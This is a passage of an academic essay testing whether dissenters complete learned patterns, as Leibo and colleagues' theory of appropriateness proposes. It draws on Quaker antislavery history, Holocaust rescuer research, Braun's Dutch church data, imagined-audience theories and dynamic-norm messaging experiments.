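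The Druze interviews mostly concern judgement rather than open dissent, since a woman can think a rule unfair and still obey it. They still count against any theory that people come to approve of the practices they grow up with. A defender of the reply could answer that women who spend much of their time together have their own conventions, including complaints about husbands and stories of successful evasion, and so are following a minority pattern after all. Researchers could test this by comparing girls who grew up hearing such complaints with girls who did not. If both groups judged the practice equally unfair, the women's conventions could not explain their judgement.

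Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) write in a footnote to *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* that others have "effectively rebutted" Turiel's model by showing that it does not fit cross-cultural data. They cite a 2022 review by the philosophers Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich. Their own position requires some such rebuttal, because they assume that people generally can't reliably tell important rules from "silly" ones, or tell whether their moral answers rest on principles that other cultures would accept. The children Turiel studied seem able to do something very close to this.

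Critics object that the line between morality and convention is not the same everywhere. In a 1993 study in Brazil and the United States, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many participants, especially poorer ones, treated such acts as moral violations, saying they were wrong even in places where people accepted them. Some people also let authority excuse harm. Daniel Kelly, Stich and colleagues reported in 2007 that people were readier to accept the whipping of a sailor if it happened centuries ago, when it was legal, than if it happened today.

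Turiel and others have replied that people can agree about harm and disagree about the facts. Some Hindus who condemn a widow for eating fish, for example, believe that it will offend her dead husband's spirit, so a rule that looks like a convention may be about harm. Defenders of Turiel's theory have also argued that legal authority, or a sailor's acceptance of naval discipline, can change whether a whipping seems unjust, even though it hurts just as much. The reply about the widow could make the theory impossible to refute, since a defender can find a believed harm behind almost any rule. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about the belief separately and showing that people who don't hold it don't condemn the widow.

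Even if Machery and Stich are right, they have refuted only a claim about where all cultures draw the line, which doesn't show that the Druze women learned from others to see their treatment as unfair. Leibo and colleagues would need evidence about how such judgements arise. For example, an experiment could tell some girls how a practice affects women and others how many families follow it. Turiel's account implies that the first group should change their judgement more, while the theory of appropriateness seems to predict the opposite. But if the first group did change more, a defender of the theory could say that the girls had already learned the rule "practices that hurt people are wrong" and were only applying it. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would then have to study children too young to have been taught the rule.

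## Did religious traditions guide the people who opposed slavery and hid Jews?

Religious dissenters are promising cases for the reply, because churches leave written records of what they taught. If a dissenter completed a pattern from scripture or from her church's past, a historian can check that the pattern was there before she acted. The historian can also find out what other members of the same church did. In most churches they went along with their neighbours, so a tradition that explains why one member refused also has to be compatible with the others going along.

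### Amos and the priest

In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1985) argues that most social critics interpret values their society already professes. They could instead claim to have discovered a new moral law, as Moses did, or try to invent one, as John Rawls did by asking which rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Walzer counts Gandhi and Orwell as connected critics, who argue with their fellow citizens from shared principles and want their common life to go well.

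Such critics always have standards to appeal to, because people want to justify what they do. Rulers in particular commit themselves in public to governing for everyone's benefit, and then break that commitment. The French revolutionaries meant little more by "equality" than equality before the law and careers open to talent, but socialists could later use the word against the middle class. Walzer quotes the novelist Ignazio Silone, who wrote that people become revolutionaries by taking seriously the principles their teachers taught them, which is nearly the same as the reply's account of a dissenter who acts on principle.

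Walzer's main example is Amos, who prophesied in Israel in the eighth century BC, when a new upper class was growing rich at the expense of the poor. Amos accuses the rich of lying down beside altars on clothes they have taken as security for loans. The charge makes sense only to people who know a law in Exodus that requires a lender who takes a neighbour's cloak to return it by sunset, because the neighbour has nothing else to sleep in. Amos also describes merchants who keep the Sabbath but are impatient for it to end so they can go back to selling grain with false weights. He says God hates their festivals and wants justice. When Amos condemns foreign nations, he appeals to no such laws and mentions only atrocities, such as killing pregnant women and carrying off whole populations.

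Could anyone have identified Amos's pattern without knowing that he would dissent? An observer who knew the laws of Exodus could have listed the law of the pledge among the things a critic might invoke. But the same observer would also have listed the laws on sacrifice, which Amaziah, the priest at Beth-El, was carrying out. Walzer grants that both men could cite texts and would have found supporters in the crowd. He thinks Amos had the better of the argument, partly because Amaziah offered no defence of his view of the religion. Amaziah's silence is weak evidence, though, because the only account of their quarrel is in the book of Amos.

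Walzer also denies that Amos had an easy task because ancient Israel's moral tradition was unusually coherent. He argues that the tradition was full of disputes, that the prophets picked out the parts they thought mattered most, and that its later coherence was largely their work. This is a difficulty for the reply that dissenters complete a pattern already in their tradition. If Amos helped make justice central to Israelite religion, a modern reader who finds it there and concludes that Amos was completing that pattern is explaining him partly by his own success.

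### Can a connected critic condemn shared values?

A connected critic can easily expose hypocrisy, but it is less clear how she can criticize a value that everyone sincerely holds. *Society against societies* illustrates this problem with the example of a caste society. If a society is just when people live by their shared understandings, and those include caste, critics may complain that the system is badly run but have no grounds for condemning caste itself. Walzer answers that people everywhere fail to meet the standards they profess, and he suspects that a society without this gap exists mainly in science fiction. For small, closed communities such as the Amish, he suggests that a critic can appeal to a wider tradition to which the community also belongs, such as Protestantism.

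Reviewing Walzer's later book *The Company of Critics* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Brian Barry objected that an appeal to local values in the American South could at most have produced stronger norms about treating slaves decently. Abolition, he argued, needed people in the North who took "all men are created equal" seriously and applied it to everyone. This objection has some force against Walzer, but it is weaker against the reply, because Northerners had learned that sentence from the Declaration of Independence. People can learn a principle that applies to all of humanity from a particular school or church.

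Barry's other point is a bigger problem for the reply. He accepts that a critic has to connect with something her listeners already believe, but calls this condition very weak, because every modern society contains many different ideas. Orwell looked for the values of the English working class among miners in Wigan rather than among the followers of the fascist leader Oswald Mosley in the East End of London. He had a choice of working-class traditions, so saying that he followed one does not explain why he chose the miners'.

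Ronald Dworkin raised a similar objection in a 1983 exchange with Walzer in The New York Review of Books. Americans had given some medical care according to need and sold the rest. One could read this record as a commitment to the market with a few lapses, a commitment to need with a great many lapses, or a principled compromise. Dworkin argued that only a judgement about what justice requires could settle which reading was best. Where people disagree, he wrote, "the tradition runs out where the dispute begins". Walzer thought some interpretations could be better than others without such an outside standard. Even if one reading is best, a forecaster still has to know which one a particular person will adopt, and people on both sides of a dispute usually think theirs is the best.

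What a critic appeals to may also differ from what made her a critic. Someone who came to hate slavery after watching a whipping might still quote scripture to her congregation, because that is the argument they would accept. Walzer can ignore this difference because he is mainly concerned with how criticism works and what makes it good. But it matters here because, according to the reply, the pattern produced the dissent.

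### The Quakers and slavery

The Religious Society of Friends, or Quakers, began in England in the mid-1600s. Quakers refused to fight and believed that God could speak directly to anybody. They settled Pennsylvania in large numbers from the 1680s, and many of the richer ones bought slaves.

In April 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, near Philadelphia, petitioned their local meeting against slavery. *Transcription of Germantown Friends' Protest Against Slavery, 1688* reproduces the petition, in which they ask whether any reader would wish to be sold for life. They recall that people at sea fear strange ships because a Turkish crew might sell them into slavery. In their view, Christians who buy Africans, many of them stolen, behave worse than the Turks. According to the National Park Service, this was the first protest of its kind in Britain's North American colonies, and the four men urged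 fellow Quakers to follow their own teaching by treating all people as they would wish to be treated. The petition eventually went to the Yearly Meeting, the highest Quaker body in the region, which declined to take a position on slavery.

The four men took the golden rule from their tradition and applied it to slavery, a case their neighbours had left out. But the Quakers who turned them down had learned the golden rule too. George Fox, Quakerism's most prominent founder, had visited Barbados in 1671 and advised slaveholders there to treat their slaves gently, teach them Christianity and free them after a number of years. A master who was kind to his slaves could believe he was keeping the rule by treating them as he would want a master to treat him. Quakers also valued unity and preferred to put off divisive questions. Their tradition therefore gave them reasons both to oppose slavery and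 to leave it alone.

The conformists therefore matter as much as the dissenters. Suppose that all the Quakers who opposed slavery and all those who owned slaves had learned the golden rule. Knowing that a particular Quaker had learned it would then not help us predict which side he was on, and would save no bits in encoding his side. A historian who reads only the petitions will find the golden rule repeatedly and may conclude that it caused them. Testing that conclusion requires reading what the slaveholders believed as well.

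Other facts about the four petitioners are more informative. They had come recently from the Rhineland and other German-speaking areas, where few people had experience of African slavery, and several came from families with Mennonite connections that had suffered for their religion. They wrote in the petition that people were oppressed in Europe for conscience's sake and in Pennsylvania for their colour. They also worried what Europeans would think on hearing that Quakers sold men like cattle. In the terms of the reply, they remembered fewer precedents for slaveholding than English Quakers who traded with the Caribbean, and they had a reference group in Europe. An observer in 1687 who knew all this could reasonably have predicted that the first protest would come from somewhere like Germantown, though not which residents would sign it.

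It is harder to judge how far religious tradition guided Benjamin Lay, an English sailor and shopkeeper who had seen the cruelty of slavery in Barbados before he moved to Pennsylvania in the early 1730s. In 1737 he published a book whose title calls all slave-keepers "apostates", people who have abandoned their faith. The next year, at the Yearly Meeting in Burlington, New Jersey, he plunged a sword into a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, and spattered the people nearby with what looked like blood. The Quakers disowned him. Lay was reviving a practice of early Quakers, who had modelled themselves on the Hebrew prophets and used shocking public signs to denounce the sins of others. By 1738 most respectable Quakers wanted nothing to do with such behaviour. Lay therefore drew both his accusation and his way of delivering it from the tradition, however much he added to them.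 But everyone else at the meeting shared that tradition, and what set Lay apart was probably what he had seen in Barbados. Even that would not have been enough to predict his opposition to slavery, because other Quakers had seen the same things in Barbados and stayed there to grow sugar.

In his journal, John Woolman describes helping with the sale of a slave before he began refusing such work. In the early 1740s, when he was a young shop assistant in New Jersey, his employer sold a black woman and told him to write the bill of sale. He was uneasy, but his employer had ordered it and the buyer was an elderly Quaker, so he wrote it. He then told both men that he thought slave-keeping inconsistent with Christianity. When another Quaker later asked him to draw up a similar document, he refused. The account by Leibo and colleagues would lead us to expect this of a principle that gains strength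 with practice. However, Woolman began the journal more than ten years after the sale, when he was already a well-known opponent of slavery, and he may have remembered his early unease as clearer than it was.

Woolman persuaded people quietly. He visited slaveholders at home, and in 1754 he published an essay against slavery with the approval of the Quaker committee that controlled publications. In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting agreed to bar from its business meetings any Quaker who bought or sold slaves, and it sent Woolman and several others to urge owners to free the people they held. In 1776 it told local meetings to disown members who refused to free their slaves.

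The golden rule was the same in 1776 as in 1688, so it cannot by itself explain why the meeting changed its mind. In the meantime, a generation of reformers had gained influence, and a war on the Pennsylvania frontier had driven many Quakers out of politics in the 1750s. Some saw the war as God's punishment for their sins, including slavery. After 1776, a Quaker who freed his slaves was doing what his church required on pain of expulsion. He was a dissenter only by the standards of his non-Quaker neighbours. Anyone who knew his religion could have predicted that he would free his slaves, though the same prediction would have failed in 1700.

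"Quaker" therefore names a good antislavery pattern only from about the time the dissenters won. People today know Quakers as opponents of slavery because of what Woolman's generation did, just as Walzer's readers know Israelite religion in the form the prophets gave it. A fair test of the reply would use evidence from before 1758. Wills and estate inventories record which Quakers owned slaves, and meeting records show who belonged to which congregation. A researcher could use these records to predict which owners would free their slaves early, based on facts such as where they had lived and whom they had married, and then compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of predictions based on wealth alone.

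### What rescuers said about their motives

Historians know a handful of early Quaker dissenters by name, whereas social scientists have interviewed hundreds of people who hid Jews during the Second World War. *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust* (Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley, 2005) cites an earlier estimate that about half of one per cent of people in the occupied countries took part in rescue. Most rescuers therefore departed from local practice, but in a few places, such as the French Protestant village of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon, so many people hid refugees that helping was the local practice.

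Samuel Oliner owed his life to a rescuer. In YES! Magazine's *Can Love Save the World?* (2001), he recalls that Balwina Piecuch helped him when he was a boy in Poland, and that he then worked for a childless couple who never learned he was Jewish. Because the couple didn't know they were defying anyone, only Piecuch was a dissenter by the definition used here. Oliner became a sociologist, and in 1988 he and Pearl Oliner published *The Altruistic Personality*, which compares 406 rescuers, whose deeds other evidence had confirmed, with 126 people who had lived in occupied Europe and had not rescued anyone.

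The Oliners sorted the rescuers by what had prompted their first act of help. For 52%, it was the norms of a group they cared about, such as a church or a resistance network, often conveyed by someone in authority. For 37%, it was empathy with a person in distress, and for 11%, it was a principle such as justice. If we take these figures at face value, the first group fits the reply's minority pattern and the last fits its higher-order pattern, which together account for 63% of the sample. The rescuers moved by empathy are harder for the reply to explain. A defender can say that they too had learned to respond to suffering, but must then explain why their neighbours, who had presumably learned it as well, did not help.

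The shares come from what people said decades later about a moment of great fear, and interviewers had to decide which category each story belonged in. Someone whose priest asks her to take in a starving child could reasonably appear in all three. The shares also don't show how common each motive was among people who did nothing, many of whom also had churches, principles and feelings of pity. Most rescuers and non-rescuers were Christians, and the Oliners found that the two groups differed little in how religious they were. They thought rescuers were distinguished by "extensivity", which Einolf (2010) describes as a readiness to take on commitments and responsibilities towards a wide range of people. A Christian who thought that "neighbour" included Jews had a reason to help that others who heard the same sermon might not have had. But the Oliners measured extensivity after the war, when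 the rescuers had already helped people outside their own group.

Midlarsky and colleagues tried to make the comparison stricter. They studied 80 rescuers, 73 bystanders and 43 people who had left Europe before the war, all living in North America when interviewed around 1991. Many of the bystanders had lived next door to a rescuer. The researchers chose rescuers whom nobody had previously interviewed or honoured, because medals and publicity might have changed how they saw themselves, and found them through the survivors they had saved. The groups came from the same countries and religious backgrounds, so belonging to a particular church could not explain their different behaviour.

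Midlarsky and colleagues could correctly classify 93.1% of participants as rescuers or non-rescuers using only questionnaires about empathy, social responsibility, willingness to take risks and similar traits. Guessing "non-rescuer" every time would have been right for 59%. But rescuers made up 41% of the sample and only about half a per cent of the population. Suppose the questionnaires had worked equally well on 100,000 people in occupied Europe, 500 of them future rescuers. Researchers would have correctly identified about 466 of the 500, but would also have misclassified some 6,900 other people as rescuers. Only about one in sixteen of the people classified as rescuers would have gone on to help, though that is still nearly thirteen times better than choosing at random.

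It is also uncertain whether the rescuers had these traits in 1942. Their average age at the interview was 73, and hiding people for months or years might make anyone bolder and more independent. The emigrants, who had never had the chance to help or refuse, scored very close to the bystanders, so refusing to help had probably not made the bystanders colder. But the rescuers may have been unusual beforehand, or rescuing may have changed them, and the study's data fit both explanations.

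The story of Jonas, a Lithuanian carpenter, in the blog post *Research: Rescuers during the Holocaust* shows how much a first act could change a person. At first he planned to save only one Jewish child. Later he dug hiding places beside his house, realised he had room for more people, and stood at crossroads looking for Jews on the run. In the end he sheltered twelve. By then he had many precedents for hiding Jews, most of them his own earlier acts. If an interviewer had asked him afterwards what sort of man he was, he might have described the person he had become rather than the person he was when he first decided to help.

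### The effect of being asked

Fogelman, in *The Rescuer Self*, reports that most rescuers began after somebody asked them for help. Varese and Yaish (2000), in *The importance of being asked*, reanalysed data on people who did and did not rescue Jews, and found that a direct request made rescue substantially more likely. Being asked made people face a choice they could otherwise have avoided thinking about, as a friend's invitation to join Freedom Summer did.

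The pattern that led a rescuer to help might therefore have had no effect if nobody had asked for help. Two members of the same church could have had identical principles and memories, yet one could be counted as a rescuer and the other as a conformist because only one had a Jewish acquaintance. Some of the conformists whose inaction counts against the tradition may never have been asked. A fair comparison would include only people who were asked, and compare those who agreed with those who refused.

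Varese and Yaish found that few people who were asked to help refused. They suspect this is because Jews did not ask at random, but turned to people they knew and used go-betweens they trusted. People who were likely to help had given some sign of it, and so were asked. If so, part of the apparent effect of being asked comes from being the kind of person others thought it was safe to ask.

This selection makes the effect of a request harder to measure, but it is also the best evidence in the rescuer studies that people could identify future dissenters in advance. The Jews who were choosing whom to approach could be killed if they guessed wrong. They had to judge from what they knew of someone's character, friendships and past behaviour, which is the information that should matter according to the reply. Nobody recorded their reasons at the time, so we can't tell how often they relied on a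 person's religion. If survivors' early testimonies mention choosing a household because of its church, researchers could check whether those households agreed more often than others.

The reported rate of refusal is low, and the true rate was almost certainly higher. A family whose neighbours turned them away may not have lived to report it, and a neighbour who refused has good reason to forget it. Some of the bystanders in Midlarsky and colleagues' study may have been asked for help and done nothing, since the study's definition of a bystander allowed for this. The records of Yad Vashem, the Israeli institution that honours rescuers, have the same gap, because they depend on testimony about rescues and are much more likely to include those in which somebody survived.

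### Catholics among Protestants

In *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, Braun (2016) used maps of Jewish homes and churches in the Netherlands, rather than interviews, to study which Jews evaded deportation. His data cover 93% of the country's Jews. Jews were more likely to evade deportation if they lived closer to a Catholic church in a mostly Protestant region, or closer to a Protestant church in a Catholic region.

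Places with a mixture of churches might also have had more tolerant inhabitants or better hiding places, which could have produced the same correlation. To address this, Braun compared Jews within the same municipality, which removes any influence that affected the whole town equally, such as a helpful mayor. He also used each village's distance from Delft, a centre of missionary activity from which Catholicism had spread outwards in rings. That distance affected how many Catholics a village had, but is unlikely to have affected how its people felt about Jews in 1942 in any other way. The correlation remained with both methods, but neither fully rules out differences among the Jews themselves. Those who lived near a minority church may have had more friends in it. According to a review of Braun's later book in Contemporary Church History, Jews were more likely to survive when their circles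 overlapped with those of isolated minorities, for example through a doctor's patients or a shop's customers.

Braun's design is well suited to testing what a tradition contributes because it includes the conformists. Catholics in the Protestant north and the Catholic south had the same catechism and saints, yet Catholic churches were associated with escape where Catholics were few. According to a review of his later book, *Protectors of Pluralism*, Braun attributes this to a church's local position rather than to anything inherent in its religion. If he had studied only the Catholic rescuers of the north, he might have credited Catholic teaching for rescue work that Protestants did equally well in the south.

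Braun's pattern is also easy to identify without knowing who dissented. Anyone with a 1930 census could have marked the places where Catholics or Protestants were in the minority, ten years before the Germans invaded. This would have forecast dissent by neighbourhood, but not by household. Even a strong correlation between churches and survival does not prove that churchgoers hid people.

A defender of the reply can say that members of a local minority learn to rely on one another's approval and are used to living differently from their neighbours. Hiding Jews would then continue a pattern they had practised for generations. But Braun also argues that members of a small, close congregation can build a secret network with less risk of betrayal, which has little to do with patterns. People in the majority church nearby may have been just as willing to help but had no safe way to organise it.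 The review in Contemporary Church History adds that the theory applies only to rescue that is collective and secret, and lists exceptions in other countries where religious minorities did not stand out as rescuers.

German and Dutch police records include people who were caught, so they could help show whether minorities were more willing to hide Jews or just better at keeping it secret. If minorities were just better at secrecy, members of majority churches should have tried to hide Jews about as often, and the police should have caught them more often. If minorities were more willing, members of majority churches should have made fewer attempts, including failed ones.

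## Can an imagined audience, such as posterity or God, guide action?

When the Quakers disowned Benjamin Lay in 1738, he lost the group whose approval might have sustained him, yet he went on condemning slavery until he died in 1759. The reply that dissenters are completing a higher-order or minority pattern could still cover him if he was acting on the verdict he expected from God. If people can act on the verdict they expect from an imagined audience, even a dissenter with no supporters has a pattern to complete.

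### Appeals to a higher court

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James argued that a man has as many social selves as there are groups whose opinion he cares about. One of them, the potential social self, depends on the recognition of people he may never meet. When he defies his family and his club, or leaves his church for another, the thought of "other and better possible social judges" helps him bear the loss of the approval he has now. He may even expect never to be known to the future generations who would approve of him. James identified the highest of these judges with God.

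James allows that people differ a good deal in how strongly they feel such a judge's presence. But he is sure that those who say they have none "deceive themselves", since only an animal that did not live in groups could lack one entirely. He finds a hope of recognition even in cases that seem to lack it. Job says he will trust God even if God slays him, but according to James, Job revelled in the thought that God would recognise his worship afterwards. Believers once tested their piety by asking whether they were willing to be damned for the glory of God, and James thinks that probably nobody said yes without feeling sure that God would give them credit for it.

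If a dissenter says she thought of God or posterity, she confirms James's claim, and if she says she thought of neither, he concludes that she is mistaken about herself. He offers no independent sign of self-deception, so no testimony could count against him. His remark that people differ in how much they think of such an audience is more useful, because it can be tested. A researcher could ask people in advance how often they wonder what God or posterity would think of them, then see whether those who wonder most hold out longest after their friends desert them.

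Adam Smith had described a similar judge in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He argued that we learn to see our conduct by watching how other people react to it, and later by imagining how an impartial, well-informed spectator would react. Someone whom the public condemns unjustly can appeal to this spectator, "the man within the breast". Smith admitted in later editions that the appeal can fail, because the imagined spectator begins to waver when real people are loud and unanimous. He discussed Jean Calas, an innocent Protestant merchant whom the authorities in Toulouse executed in 1762 for murdering his son. Smith thought that only religion could console a man in that position. His account implies that unanimous condemnation should shake dissenters who rely on an imagined human spectator more than those who rely on God, a prediction that researchers could test.

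The American philosopher George Herbert Mead described the imagined audience as a whole community rather than a single judge. His best-known book, *Mind, Self, and Society*, was compiled after his death from student notes and unpublished manuscripts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*, so the exact wording may not always be his. In it, Mead says that a person can stand against the disapproval of an entire community only by setting up a higher community that "out-votes the one we find". To do this, the person has to take in the voices of the past and the future. Mead also says that a person who demands freedom from fixed conventions appeals from a narrow community to a larger one with fewer restrictions on rights, "even if the appeal be made to posterity". The widest community he describes is the "thought world", which includes all rational beings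 and the authors whose books a person reads.

The Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin extended the idea from defiance to speech in general. In notes from around 1960, he wrote that every speaker addresses a listener but also presupposes a "superaddressee" who would understand the words perfectly. Different periods have imagined this superaddressee as God, absolute truth, science or the court of history. Because Bakhtin attributes one to every speaker, the idea cannot explain why one person dissents and another conforms.

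Charles Evans Hughes applied the idea to judges. In 1928, after serving as an associate justice of the US Supreme Court and before returning as Chief Justice, he wrote that a dissent in a court of last resort is an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day", when a later decision might correct what the dissenting judge believes is the court's mistake. Hughes's future court is the easiest to study of the imagined audiences described here, because it will work from statutes and earlier decisions that the dissenter can also read.

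### Who writes the verdict?

Posterity cannot supply precedents because future people have not judged anything yet, so a dissenter who appeals to their verdict may be inventing it herself. Suppose Alice refuses the apple because she thinks people in a hundred years will be ashamed that anyone ate apples. Her host eats his, confident that those same people will laugh at her scruples. Each imagines a posterity that shares the opinion they already held.

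Mead's account makes the difficulty worse. He says that whether we belong to a larger community depends on whether our actions call out a response there that then influences our conduct. His example is international trade, in which customers in South America react to what American sellers do and the sellers have to take notice. Posterity can react to Alice, but its reaction will never reach her. By this standard, she can belong to the community of authors she reads, whose opinions are in print, but hardly to a community of people not yet born.

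James gives a better answer in a footnote. He observes that when someone appeals to an ideal judge, every quality the judge approves of is one that the person's actual fellows approved of first. They once admired his courage, but they call it impertinence now that he has used it against them. He appeals to a judge who is not misled by interest or prejudice and so would still see it as courage. On this view, the imagined audience does have precedents in all the occasions when real people praised courage or honesty. Alice might likewise remember her host praising a man who returned a stolen watch, and imagine a judge who applies the same standard to apples.

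An imagined audience can guide action in this way, but it then becomes less important. The precedents come from Alice's neighbours, and the rule that links watches to apples is a higher-order pattern. If we already know the rule, adding a judge who endorses it does not improve our forecast. Similarly, if a believer has learned God's opinions from scripture and sermons, the predictions come from the religious tradition.

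Even believers seem to base their idea of God's verdict partly on their own opinions. In 2009, the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues reported studies in which they changed people's opinions, for instance by having them give a speech about the death penalty. Participants' estimates of God's opinion shifted with their own, while their estimates of other people's opinions shifted much less. We therefore cannot treat a dissenter's report of what God wants as evidence of an independent influence on her. The studies leave open whether God's imagined verdict can restrain people, since the participants were giving opinions and had no sacrifice to make.

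An imagined audience may help a dissenter persist more than it helps her decide what to do. James writes that a man defies his family "for motives of honor and conscience", and that the thought of better judges then strengthens him in his course. If so, knowing a dissenter's imagined audience could help us predict whether she will persist after losing her friends, but we would need some other pattern to predict what she will refuse.

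A researcher could test whether posterity's verdict affects Alice's choice by changing what she expects the verdict to be. Alice first records how she expects people to view eating apples a century from now. The researcher then gives her good evidence that nearly everyone will eat them and approve. If she comes to expect approval and starts eating apples, the expected verdict was guiding her; if she expects approval and still refuses, it was not. If she instead replies that posterity will agree with her a century later than she had thought, she is adjusting the audience to fit her decision.

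### Trends and past reversals

People have some evidence about the future. They can see which way opinion is moving, and they know that majorities have changed their minds before. Rosa Parks kept her seat about a year and a half after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools, so she had grounds to think that segregation on buses would not last either. Extrapolating from a trend fits the theory of appropriateness well, because a pattern-completion network continues sequences.

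But the passengers who stood up could have heard about the same ruling. A trend that everybody can see does not explain why one person acts on it and the others wait. Many early dissenters also acted against the trend. When the Germantown petitioners protested in 1688, slavery in the colonies was growing, and it kept growing for generations. If they had judged posterity's opinion by the direction of events, they would have expected their great-grandchildren to own more slaves and think nothing of it. Trends better explain why people join a cause that is already under way.

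Past reversals do not depend on the current direction of opinion, and Hughes took part in one. In 1923 the Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia, with three justices dissenting. In 1937 Hughes wrote the opinion that overruled that decision and upheld a similar law in the state of Washington. Four justices dissented, and the Court has never adopted their view. Both groups of dissenters could point to earlier courts that had corrected themselves. Those reversals showed that some majorities had been wrong, but a justice needed other grounds for deciding that the current majority was wrong before he could expect a later court to agree.

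The record of vindicated dissenters can be used to support almost any cause. In March 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, gave a speech in which he called the inequality of the races a great truth that the world had not yet accepted. He compared it with the discoveries of Galileo and William Harvey, which many of their contemporaries had rejected, and said he was confident that it would be universally acknowledged. Abolitionists could have cited Galileo too. The record also exaggerates how often posterity vindicates dissenters, because people retell the stories of those who turned out to be right and forget most of the others.

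### Telling people that a minority is growing

If people respond to a verdict they expect in the future, telling them that a minority practice is spreading should make them more willing to adopt it, even while most people still do the opposite. Sparkman and Walton (2017), in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, tested this in three online and two field experiments. They compared telling people how many others do something now (a static message) with telling them that the number is changing (a dynamic message).

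In one field experiment, people at a café on the Stanford campus filled in a survey before lunch. Some read that 30% of Americans make an effort to limit how much meat they eat, others read that 30% *have started* to do so, and a control group read about cutting down on social media. Everyone then received a $5 voucher for the café, which let the researchers track what they bought without their knowing, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on Changing Norms Can Spur Eco-Friendly Behavior* explains. According to Stanford News (2017), 34% of those who had read that people were changing ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% of those who had read the other message about meat. The control group's rate was 21%, so reading about the change raised the rate by 13 percentage points. The other field experiment used signs in laundry rooms for about 1,200 graduate students during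 a drought. A sign stating that residents were changing, and that most now used full loads, reduced laundry loads and water use over three weeks. This result is less relevant to dissent because most residents already used full loads.

In the online experiments, participants who read about the change expected people to eat less meat in the future, and this expectation partly explained their own interest in eating less. Sparkman and Walton call this preconformity, meaning that people conform now to a norm they expect later. This is close to acting for an imagined audience whose verdict people infer from a trend. But participants also concluded that eating less meat must matter to the people who were changing, and that explanation involves only the opinions of people alive today.

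Later tests have mostly found much smaller effects or none. *Shifting norms, static behaviour* (Aldoh, Sparks and Harris, 2024) used a stricter comparison with 1,294 British participants. Everyone who received a message read that 33% of British people had taken steps to eat less meat in 2020. One version said the figure had risen every year for five years, and the other said it had stayed roughly the same. Some participants also saw a graph, which in the rising version climbed from about 20% in 2016. A straight line through those two figures passes 50% in about 2025, so people who saw it could work out that a majority was coming. The rising version did not improve attitudes, interest or intentions overall, either immediately or a week later. Adding the graph made the rising message more effective at first, but did not increase the change over the following week.

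Results from real restaurants are no better. Çoker, Pechey and colleagues (2022), in *A dynamic social norm messaging intervention to reduce meat consumption*, randomised when 22 store restaurants in the UK displayed a message about changing habits. The estimated effect on the share of meat dishes sold was almost exactly zero, with an uncertainty of only about 1.6 percentage points either way. The blog post *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions* reports that restaurants often displayed the message inconsistently. It also describes four field experiments from 2020, in which Sparkman and colleagues put such messages on menus. Vegetarian orders rose by 1 to 2.5 points in three, not always significantly, and fell by 3.7 points in the fourth.

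*Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026), a meta-analysis of 79 studies, found an overall correlation of between 0.03 and 0.10 between dynamic norm messages and environmental behaviour. Even at 0.10, the messages account for only about 1% of the variation in what people do. Messages worked better when they described people in general rather than a specific group, and when they mentioned approval as well as behaviour.

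Some of the failures are weak evidence about imagined audiences, because few people remembered the message. In a later study by Çoker and colleagues, described in the same blog post, interviewers spoke to 155 customers of workplace cafeterias that had displayed banners and floor stickers for eight weeks. Only three recalled the message correctly. The British online study had a different problem. Many people may already have known about the trend, and if the comparison group expected the same future, the experiment could not measure the effect of that expectation. In an earlier study by Aldoh and colleagues, more than 80% of participants expected meat consumption to fall.

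Aldoh and colleagues also mention an experiment on red meat that comes closer to testing an expected verdict. The trend message had no advantage overall, but its effect depended on whether participants expected others to approve of eating less red meat in the future. Those who expected approval had stronger intentions to cut down. We would expect this result if the reply is correct, but also if people who already wanted to eat less meat assumed that the future would agree with them. Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning people to see evidence of future approval or future indifference.

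### Asking people about their legacy

Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber tested this more directly in *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015). They first found that people who cared more about leaving a positive legacy also reported more environmentally friendly behaviour. They then asked some participants to write a short essay about how they wanted future generations to remember them. Compared with a control group, these participants gave more of a possible bonus payment to an environmental charity and expressed stronger intentions to protect the environment.

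The legacy essay made participants think about posterity, but each participant decided what posterity would admire. The result is therefore equally consistent with an imagined audience guiding people and with people making up its verdict themselves. A follow-up could tell half the participants that future generations will likely care most about the climate and the other half that they will likely care most about curing disease, then let everyone divide a donation between two charities, one for each cause. If the legacy essay moved each half towards the cause it had heard about, that would suggest the expected verdict affects the choice. Being remembered is also a kind of reward, and James's dissenter acts without expecting it.

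None of these studies required participants to dissent. Someone can order a meatless lunch with a free voucher without thinking that eating meat is wrong, and nobody at the café will punish her for it. People who give away part of a bonus are doing something most of their neighbours would praise. We cannot infer from these small effects how large the influence would be on someone facing prison. It could be smaller, because an expected verdict that barely changes a lunch order may have no effect when the penalty is real. It could also be larger for a few people who have thought about God or posterity for years, and an average over thousands of diners would not show this.

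Conscientious objectors would be better subjects because in many countries they have to apply for exemption, so researchers could question them before the authorities decide. Researchers could ask applicants how they expect God, their families and later generations to judge them, then record which of the rejected applicants report for duty. If the judgments applicants expected from absent audiences helped predict who reported, even after accounting for each applicant's own principles and the support of living friends, this would suggest that the imagined audience helps explain their decisions.

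## Do people in conformity and obedience experiments dissent when the reply says they should?

In the best-known experiments in social psychology, unlike in the studies of meatless lunches, people could dissent only by contradicting everyone else in the room or defying a scientist to his face. The experimenters also chose which examples each person saw, so we can use their results to test the reply.

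### What the reply predicts

Suppose Alice wants to refuse an apple while eight other people eat theirs, and then a ninth person refuses one. Under Leibo and colleagues' definition of a convention, seeing this precedent should make her more likely to refuse, but the definition does not specify by how much. Only one of the nine examples favours refusing, so we should expect a sharp rise only if the ninth diner reminds Alice of a pattern she already knows, such as "guests may decline food", bringing it into her workspace. In that case, the first refusal should have most of the effect and later ones should add little.

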